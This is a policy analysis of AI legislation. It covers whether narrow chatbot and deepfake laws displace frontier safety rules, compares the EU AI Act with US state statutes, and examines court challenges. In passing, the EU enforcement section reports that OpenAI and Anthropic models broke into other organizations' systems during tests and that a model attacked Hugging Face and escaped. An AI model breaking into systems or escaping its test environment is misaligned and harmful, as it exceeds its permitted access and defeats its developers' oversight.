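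### Experiments in which an easy measure displaced a costly one

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on support for a carbon tax. In the first, they told participants about a tax of $40 per ton and a "nudge", a measure that steers choices without forbidding anything, which would enroll electricity customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. They then asked participants to imagine being policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so choosing the nudge did not rule out the tax.

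| Study | Nudge | Support for the tax, offered alone | Support for the tax, offered with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | Renewable energy | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, tax described mildly | Renewable energy | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, tax's costs spelled out | Renewable energy | 46% | 38% |
| Later study, tax's costs spelled out | Renewable energy | 45% | 26% |
| Later study, tax's costs spelled out | Retirement savings | 44% | 44% |

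Chance could explain the drops in the two repeat rows, but the last two rows are more informative. A nudge that enrolled workers in a pension plan had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have treated the renewable energy plan as a substitute for the tax.

The effect also appeared among alumni of a policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. When asked about the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who had already considered the nudge. In a similar study with members of the public, considering the nudge first reduced support for the tax, but not the reverse. If AI laws work the same way, a deepfake law could reduce support for frontier rules, but a frontier law wouldn't reduce support for a deepfake law.

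Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, found a similar effect in Japan, where the government had urged people to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. About four years after that campaign, he surveyed 12,000 people and asked half of them to tick off the energy-saving steps they had taken (Scientific American, *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*). The people who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher carbon tax (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*).

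Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't seen it the first time, and support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with only one very easy step had no effect. He concluded that the surveys had made people feel they had "done enough". A dozen AI laws may therefore give voters a much stronger sense of progress than one minor law.

Attention is the other possible mechanism. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who had read about policies aimed at individual behavior were more likely to propose similar policies, to blame individuals rather than organizations, and to donate to a group that educates individuals rather than one that seeks systemic reform. The legislative equivalent would be a committee that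 spends its session on chatbots and comes to think of AI policy as chatbot policy.

Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, write that companies opposed to regulation have long encouraged the public to focus on individual behavior. AI companies could try something similar by backing narrow laws, hoping to avoid broader ones. But the main trade groups, NetChoice and CCIA, haven't acted as if they expect this to work. They fought Connecticut's chatbot rules as well as its frontier chapter.

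### When the effect disappears

Other researchers have looked for the same effect and found little or nothing. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) showed people in Iran and Australia different mixes of lifestyle changes and government policies. The mix made no difference to support for government policies in any of three samples. The first experiment had only about 100 people per group in each country, so it could have missed a small effect. The second had about 200 per group and showed each participant only one kind of measure, which should have made any effect easier to see.

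Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that national differences may explain the disagreement. They also point out that *Costly Distractions* asked participants to propose their own policies, which may have prompted them to repeat what they had just read.

Whether individuals or companies pay also seems to matter. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, repeated Werfel's checklist with about 3,200 Americans. They described a state carbon tax either as costing the average consumer about $60 more a month or as making industries such as cement pay for their emissions. The checklist reduced support only when individuals paid, and only when the researchers hadn't also asked people to connect their actions to their values. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* describes three US surveys with a similar result.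 Reminding people of what they had already done made them feel they had done enough, but also made them more supportive of a carbon tax on companies.

This is good news for frontier rules, because a few rich companies pay for them. A voter who thinks her state has already dealt with deepfakes wouldn't save money by opposing safety audits at OpenAI.

Relief also has to be large to end majority support for frontier rules. In the survey of Utah voters mentioned earlier, more than 70 percent wanted AI companies held seriously liable for serious harm. If frontier rules started with similar support, a 15-point drop, as in the first carbon-tax study, would still leave about 55 percent in favor. That drop could matter more to a legislator looking for a reason not to act.

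An easy measure can even increase support for a harder one. Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) summarizes a study by Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer, who found that people became more willing to support costly climate policies when symbolic measures accompanied them. The study links support to whether people think elites share the burden. That would be an argument for bundling frontier rules with easier measures, but frontier rules already put the burden on elites, so they have less to gain.

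The 2019 experiments also suggest that being clear about a small measure's limits can protect support for a larger one. When the researchers told people that the renewable energy nudge would cut emissions only slightly, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent and support for the nudge didn't fall significantly. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small measures as steps toward a larger goal. A supporter of frontier rules could therefore vote for a deepfake law while making clear that it does nothing about biological weapons.

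### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers have also studied distraction within AI, but they have mostly studied whether a focus on catastrophic risk draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation, as its critics say. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the US and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later two experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

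The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce the ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The smaller rise in the third could have been chance.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who saw the existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

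These experiments can't settle the question about legislation, because reading five headlines is a much weaker experience than watching a governor sign a law. The second experiment also measured support for AI policies, but the article gives results only for the ratings described above. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open any effect on regulators' agendas and funding.

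They also found that people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, which suggests that the public thinks of them as different problems. If so, voters would see a deepfake law as more like the pension nudge than the renewable energy nudge, and it should take little support from frontier rules. But people who rate the two risks separately may think of regulating AI as one task, so a deepfake law could still reduce support for frontier rules.

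Laws could also relieve the pressure for frontier rules by settling the issues that get people involved, which would leave voters with less reason to call their legislators about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. But the frontier laws passed so far haven't depended on mass pressure. Illinois's, for example, came out of private negotiations.

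### Early laws that prepare stricter ones

Climate researchers have also studied momentum, under the name of policy sequencing. They suggest that a government should start with measures that create supporters, then use that support to pass stricter ones. *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives two examples. Early support for renewable energy created companies that later lobbied for stronger climate policy. The California Air Resources Board, set up in the 1960s, spent a decade building expertise and trust on air quality, which later helped the state run a market in emissions permits.

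*Step by Step* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, recommends concentrating subsidies on particular industries so that their investors have something to protect. For *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023), Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues surveyed Swiss voters shortly before a referendum that included higher carbon prices. They found that early policies with visible benefits can also increase voters' support for later, costlier ones.

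Laws on other AI harms create few groups with a stake in frontier rules. A deepfake law might create business for companies that detect or label AI images, but those companies gain nothing from a rule about biological weapons. A child-safety law strengthens parents' groups, which may then ask for a stricter one. Expertise transfers better, since an attorney general who enforces a chatbot law learns how AI companies document their testing. That knowledge would help more with enforcing frontier rules than with passing them.

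A weak frontier law is a better first step toward a strong one. Illinois's audit requirement will create a small industry of auditors who depend on it and would presumably lobby to keep it. Incident reports will give officials evidence about how often things go wrong. California's SB 53 also gave New York and Illinois a text to build on.

### California and Congress

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 is the case that best fits the relief hypothesis. By his office's count, he had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Several dealt with deceptive AI content in elections, and others covered sexual deepfakes and digital copies of performers. In his veto message, he mentioned the legislature's other proposals on current risks such as deepfakes and misinformation. Because he had signed so many AI bills, he could veto the frontier bill without appearing inactive on AI.

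But the narrower bills can't have used up the legislature's time or will, since it passed SB 1047 in the same session. Newsom also had other reasons to veto SB 1047, including OpenAI's opposition and his own objection to the size threshold. In his veto message, he even made a relief argument against SB 1047 itself, warning that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Any relief the 2024 bills provided was brief. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and two weeks later he signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, so the record is consistent with either a short delay in frontier rules or a lasting weakening of them.

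The 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, didn't satisfy its own supporters either. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, the day he signed SB 243. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that lobbies for startups, reports that AB 1064's backers then turned it into a ballot initiative. Since SB 243 didn't end the campaign for a stronger law on the same subject, it probably did even less to end the campaign for frontier rules.

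The main test in Congress of whether such laws relieve the pressure for frontier rules is the Take It Down Act, which the president signed in May 2025. The Act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Six weeks after the signing, the Senate struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so senators did not treat AI legislation as finished after passing one law.

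Blackburn's package, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all followed within 15 months. Momentum doesn't explain them well, because Congress was also reacting to new models and AI incidents. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and none of these had become law by early December 2026.

### Counting laws across the states

Engine reports that legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. Close to 100 of them, in 34 states, were about chatbots, and at least a dozen of those became law. Illinois's SB 315 was the only new full frontier law.

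On these numbers, about one chatbot bill in eight passed, which is close to the rate for all AI bills in 2025. Chatbot laws are common mainly because so many legislators wrote chatbot bills. The gap between chatbot and frontier rules is wider when counted by state. If each chatbot law came from a different state, about a third of the states that considered chatbot bills enacted one. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found frontier bills in at least a dozen states, so at most about one in 12 of those states enacted a full frontier law that year.

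The counts are rough. For example, Engine lists Tennessee's SB 1493 as a felony law, although legislators had turned it into a study. Engine's review concentrates on 2026, so the table below adds earlier chatbot laws in New York, Illinois and Utah. A dash means that the review and the laws already described here include nothing under that heading. The state may still have such a law.

| State | Party in control, 2026 | Chatbots | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Frontier rules |
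|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Companion chatbots | Election and sexual deepfakes; labels | Full law |
| New York | Democratic | Companion chatbots | – | Full law |
| Illinois | Democratic | AI therapy | – | Full law, with audits |
| Connecticut | Democratic | Companion chatbots | Labels | Whistleblowers only |
| Washington | Democratic | Companion chatbots | Digital likenesses; sexual deepfakes | None |
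| Oregon | Democratic | Companion chatbots | – | None |
| Colorado | Democratic | AI therapy | – | None |
| Maine | Democratic | AI therapy | – | None |
| Nebraska | Republican | Conversational AI | – | None |
| Tennessee | Republican | Posing as a mental health professional | – | None |
| Utah | Republican | Mental health chatbots | Sexual deepfakes | None |

All four states with frontier provisions also have a chatbot law, which counts against any strong claim that such laws relieve the pressure for frontier rules. But the table can't show that chatbot laws help, because it includes only states that have passed one. The deepfake column is even less informative because, according to Engine, dozens of states acted on nonconsensual intimate images in 2025, leaving few states without such a law for comparison.

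Party control is an alternative explanation for the apparent momentum. Democrats fully controlled about a third of state governments in 2026, so if frontier provisions had landed in four states at random, the chance of Democrats fully controlling all four would be about 1 percent. Legislative capacity is another possible explanation. California, New York and Illinois have large legislatures with professional staff, so they would tend to pass more laws of every kind, whether or not one law made the next easier. Either factor could also hide some relief of the pressure for frontier rules.

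The clearest sign that such laws relieve the pressure for frontier rules comes from failed bills. Utah's House speaker sided with the White House against the frontier bill and, in the same conversation, promised to move the chatbot bill. The chatbot bill gave him something else to offer, but nobody knows whether he would have supported the frontier bill without it.

### What would settle it

A survey experiment would be the cheapest test. Researchers could tell one group that their state has just passed a deepfake law, tell a second that it has passed a law on an unrelated subject such as road safety, and tell a third nothing. They would ask all three groups whether they support frontier rules. To reliably detect a drop in support from 70 to 65 percent, they would need about 1,350 people per group, or roughly 4,000 in all. Asking state legislators the same question would be more valuable,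 since they claim credit for laws and decide how to spend limited legislative time, but there are only about 7,400 of them and many wouldn't answer.

Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants only headlines about immediate harms and posted the responses publicly, so anyone could check whether those headlines lowered concern about catastrophe. That would still test attention rather than the effect of a law.

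To test this in legislatures, researchers would need a record of every AI bill in every state since about 2023, with its subject and how far it got. They could then check whether frontier bills do better or worse in the sessions after a state passes a chatbot law than in states that haven't yet passed one. Four frontier enactments are too few to compare, so researchers would have to use earlier steps, such as whether a bill gets a hearing or a committee vote.

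The best comparison would be between states where a chatbot bill barely passed and states where one barely failed, because those states should otherwise be similar. Utah's Senate rejected its 2026 bill by three votes, so the state's next session could provide one case. There may be few others, since most chatbot bills that reach a final vote pass almost unanimously.

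## Is a comprehensive AI law a better vehicle than a frontier-specific statute?

A comprehensive law can include strong frontier rules if they have their own chapter, start date and regulator, as they do in the EU AI Act. The Act gives officials more power over frontier developers than any US state law does, and its frontier duties stayed on schedule in 2026 when legislators postponed much of the rest. But it leaves a gap for models that developers use only in-house, and Colorado's broad AI law never took effect. For a US state, a frontier-specific statute looks like the safer choice.

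### How frontier rules entered a product-safety law

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated AI much as EU law regulates machinery or medical devices. It sorted AI systems by their use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no special rules for the large models on which other companies build their products, then called foundation models.

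By 2023 a single AI model could end up in thousands of products. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were moving toward stricter duties for more powerful models. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, reports that Germany, France and Italy turned against this plan in November under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

Germany, France and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, according to the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Agence Europe reports that under their plan, developers would publish data sheets about their models, and the law would focus on how people use AI. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that there would be no penalties at first.

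Taylor Wessing warned that the reversal "could jeopardize the entire AI Act". Four governments that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. These three represented nearly half, so they needed only one more government. Because one law contained all the rules, a dispute over foundation models could also have stopped the rules on hiring software.

The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act has binding duties backed by fines, which the three governments had resisted, and a code of practice similar to what they had asked for.

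This is the best evidence so far that bundling can help frontier rules pass. A separate regulation on foundation models would have contained nothing else to make the three governments compromise. But they may have been bargaining all along and might have accepted mild rules in a separate law too.

### What the Act requires of frontier developers

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act puts fairly light duties on everyone who offers what it calls a general-purpose AI model in the EU, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the legal text, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm "public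 health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

This is much broader than catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, because it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. The sixty suicides in the earlier example could count, and so could large-scale discrimination. The chapter on models is therefore close to a fused bill inside a package.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies made them. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't create such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

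The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the EU AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks. These duties also apply to models released under an open license. Developers have extra time to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025.

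A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the EU in July 2025, fills in the details of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Developers who sign that chapter agree to write a safety framework and to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. All but manipulation closely match the routes to catastrophe in SB 53, so the Code focuses the Act's very broad legal duty on roughly the same dangers.

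Separate chapters also let companies accept rules on one subject and refuse those on another. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it and Meta refused to sign.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the model duties since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in turn:

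- It can demand documents and information.
- If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code.
- It can order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market.

Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

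The AI Office prefers not to use its enforcement powers at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal talks with developers the "first tool of choice". But in late August the office sent its first formal questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information", a milder step than a request by formal decision.

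Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent one set of questions about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent another set, about copyright and summaries of training data, to more than 30 companies. The same small office has to read both sets of answers, which is a drawback of enforcing frontier rules alongside others.

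The office soon had a more urgent problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. On November 6 the office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which ones affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies had filed reports but that her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

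### What the Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025. The amendments became law the following July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
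| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without consent | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The official reason for the delay was that companies were still waiting for technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would check compliance.

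The model duties didn't depend on either. They had a central enforcer in the AI Office, and the experts finished the Code about three weeks before the duties began. If the Code had been a year late, developers would have had a similar argument for postponing their duties.

The chapter that nearly stopped the law from passing in 2023 was on time in 2026, while the older and less disputed high-risk rules fell behind schedule. One part of a law can stay on schedule while another is delayed if the two start on different dates and need different things to work. A frontier chapter that relied on the same national authorities as the high-risk rules would probably have been delayed with them.

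The Omnibus still changed the frontier rules a little. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

The amended Act promises the office "adequate resources", but legislators still have to provide them in the budget. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

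### South Korea: frontier duties in an industrial policy

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The legislature approved it in December 2024 after the ruling and opposition parties reached an agreement, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says the law combines promotion of the AI industry with basic duties on safety and transparency. The promotion may have helped both parties support the duties, though they might have reached the same agreement without it.

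South Korea's act regulates three kinds of AI. Makers of generative AI must be open about its use. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which affects people's safety or rights, need a plan to protect users and a way for humans to intervene. The third kind, "high-performance" AI, is subject to safety duties. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called these duties a world first, although the EU's had applied since the previous August.

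The law firm Cooley (2026) traces the definition of high-performance AI to the science ministry's notice about the decree that would implement South Korea's act. The notice set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as SB 53's. Developers of systems above it may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system could be both high-performance and high-impact, and would then have to follow both sets of rules.

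It is unclear whether the threshold is in force. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported in December that the ministry would finalize the decree largely as drafted. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the signed version left out the safety provisions. If that is right, the act has duties for high-performance AI but no settled rule on which systems they cover.

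The ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and temporarily suspend fines. If fines are suspended for every duty in the act, the few developers of high-performance AI will benefit from a concession to a much larger group of businesses. The EU avoided this by postponing only the rules that weren't ready.

### Colorado: one start date for everything

Colorado's 2024 act was comprehensive in a narrower sense than the EU's. It covered AI in many areas, including jobs, health care, education and housing, but had no frontier rules. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to change it spanned two years and three legislative sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

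Colorado legislators first delayed the act's start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the central idea of the old one. It also drops the requirement to assess a system's impact in advance. Companies must instead tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, let them correct errors and offer human review.

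Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored the state's new AI law. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal and replacement to worries about overregulation. As signs of those worries, it cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's May 2026 deal to delay its own AI Act. The EU deal came too late to have much influence, since Colorado's legislature passed the replacement on May 9. But the European Commission had proposed the delay the previous November, so opponents of the Colorado act already had a useful example.

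The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Colorado legislators repealed similar ones. Both sets of rules covered ordinary businesses that use software to make decisions about people. There are many such businesses, and they can lobby in every district.

If Colorado had put frontier rules in the 2024 act, the first postponement would have delayed them too, unless they had their own start date. Their supporters would have had to defend them in three sessions, while most legislators were thinking about hiring software. The parts of the act that survived in some form were consumer rights, which have obvious beneficiaries, whereas few voters would notice the loss of a safety framework.

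### Comparing the two kinds of law

The EU AI Act is the main example of a broad law with working frontier rules. The table compares it with the frontier statutes in California and Illinois.

| Question | EU AI Act | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the computing threshold? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, in Illinois |
| Who enforces the rules? | The AI Office, which also enforces other parts of the Act | The attorney general |
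| Who has a reason to oppose the law? | Model developers, and thousands of businesses that make or use high-risk AI | A few developers and their trade groups |
| Who can amend or repeal it? | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | The legislature and governor |
| Does it cover in-house models? | Mostly not, until they reach the market | Yes; California requires regular summaries of the risks |

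The threshold is easier to update in the EU. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it as needed to keep up with the technology. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, extendable by three more, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. As worded, the article allows the threshold to go up or down, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials could only raise it.

But this has little to do with the breadth of the law, because a legislature could give an agency the same power in a frontier-only statute. Whether it does so depends on how much legislators trust the agency.

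Expertise also depends more on money and staffing than on the type of law. The AI Office can call on a panel of 60 scientists, while a state attorney general's office has to cover every kind of lawbreaking. A broad law gives an agency more reasons to hire technical staff, but it also gives those staff more to do. Both effects appeared in the AI Office's first questions to developers. It could ask about safety only because it had the staff and the legal power, but it spent part of that staff's time on copyright.

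A broad law attracts more opponents, but they don't all want the same thing. The businesses that lobbied against the high-risk rules in 2026 gained nothing from weakening the model duties. Frontier rules are at risk when any group gets the law reopened, because legislators can then amend every chapter.

Bundling frontier rules with other AI rules could make them more likely to be weakened, as an invented example shows. Suppose opponents have a 10 percent chance each year of weakening a frontier-only statute. If the same rules are in a law with four other chapters, and legislators have a 10 percent chance each year of reopening each of those, the chance that they reopen at least one is 34 percent. If they also weaken the frontier chapter on one in five of those occasions, its yearly risk rises from 10 to 16 percent, and its chance of lasting five years unweakened falls from 59 to 41 percent.

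The broad law also has supporters who could protect the frontier chapter. To offset the extra risk in this example, they would have to cut the chapter's own risk from 10 percent to about 3 percent. The EU's frontier rules survived the first reopening of the law with only small changes, which is encouraging but is only one case.

**Amendment and repeal** take longer in the EU because both Parliament and the Council have to agree. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, even though legislators treated it as urgent. Illinois passed SB 315 two weeks after senators announced it and could in principle repeal it as quickly. Repealing a frontier-only statute would take nothing away from parents, workers or consumers, so probably only supporters of frontier rules would defend the statute.

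The type of law matters most for AI that companies use in-house. The EU passed the AI Act largely under its treaty power to harmonize the internal market, so most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts something on that market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the resulting exclusion, which covers models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market."

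It isn't clear that the Act applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face in July, because the model was in an internal test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and the article predicts a court fight over the question.

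Even if the official is right, a developer would have no duty to assess and reduce a model's risks until the model had already escaped, when the point is to do so beforehand. The Act does require developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials should at least know that the model exists. California's law covers in-house models directly.

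### The best case for each

The best argument for a comprehensive law is that it can pass frontier rules that opponents would block in a standalone bill. In 2023, governments representing nearly half the EU's population wanted no binding rules for foundation models, but the EU still adopted rules with larger fines than any US state has passed. This works only if the opponents want the rest of the law and can't easily get it separately. The EU had spent more than two years on a single text, so there was no separate bill on high-risk AI to pass instead. In the four US states that tried to combine child safety with frontier rules, however, legislators had separate child-safety bills.

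A comprehensive law also lets one regulator connect problems in a product with problems in the model behind it. The AI Office now supervises both OpenAI's models and the chatbots that OpenAI builds on them. The Omnibus lets the office use information from chatbot inspections only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the duties on models. Two separate statutes with two enforcers would need a special rule to allow information from product inspections to be used this way.

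The best case for a frontier-specific statute is that it can regulate how companies develop and use models, whether or not they sell them. This matters more as developers use their best models internally to write code and do research, often months before release. A frontier-specific statute also draws fewer opponents and lets negotiators focus on one subject, as they did with the Illinois audits. Legislators can include in it most of what makes the EU's rules strong, such as fines based on revenue, an expert office and a threshold that officials can change.

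A frontier-specific statute has the stronger case in the United States, mainly because Congress and the state legislatures can usually pass the popular parts of a broad AI law without the frontier rules. If legislators choose a comprehensive law anyway, they should give the frontier chapter its own start date and budget, and make its duties begin when a company trains or uses a model, even if the company never sells it.

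## Can a court challenge to one part of a bundled law bring down the rest?

Yes, but usually only if the other parts depend on the one the court strikes down. Separate chapters of a package tend to remain in force when one of them is struck down. A requirement to write a single plan covering both child safety and catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, because a judge may be unable to remove the child-safety half without rewriting the other. Even when the remaining rules should survive, it can take years for a court to confirm it.

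California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on children's online privacy and safety, shows how long it can take to settle which parts of a law survive. The legislature passed it unanimously in 2022, and NetChoice sued before it took effect. A federal judge blocked the whole law in 2023 and again in 2025. Both times the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that she had blocked too much.

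### Which arguments reach frontier rules

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak or to regulate speech based on its content. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive option would serve it. Courts apply a more lenient standard to required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product.

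The dormant commerce clause is a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Preemption requires a federal law that the state law conflicts with. Challengers also argue that a law is too vague to follow.

| Ground | Chatbot, deepfake and social-media rules | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
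|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Strong against reports on harmful content, weaker against factual labels | Applies, since developers must write and disclose things |
| Content regulation | Strong against bans on deceptive videos | Weak |
| Section 230 | Strong against duties to remove users' posts | Little to attack |
| Dormant commerce clause | Weaker where a company can change its service for one state | Stronger, since developers train one model for the whole country |
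| Preemption | Possible under the federal law on children's data | Weak unless Congress passes a frontier statute |
| Vagueness | Strong against terms like "well-being" | Weaker where the law uses numerical thresholds |

The Design Code case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), is the best guide to compelled speech. Before offering a service that children were likely to use, a company had to report on eight factors, including whether the design could expose them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and plan how to reduce the risks. Three Ninth Circuit judges concluded that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because a company has to decide what content harms children before it can say how likely they are to see it.

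California pointed out that the reports were confidential. The judges answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the speech, so confidentiality wouldn't exempt the risk summaries that SB 53 requires from review. But they also wrote that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government might not be a problem. They objected because the state had asked about children's exposure to speech it disfavored.

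Incident reports should be fairly safe under this reasoning, because whether someone stole a model's weights is a question of fact. Safety frameworks involve more judgment, such as how much risk a developer will accept, and a company could argue that the whole subject is controversial. But those judgments mostly concern what a model can do rather than which ideas people should see. The defense may be weakest for biological weapons, where the danger lies partly in what a model tells its users.

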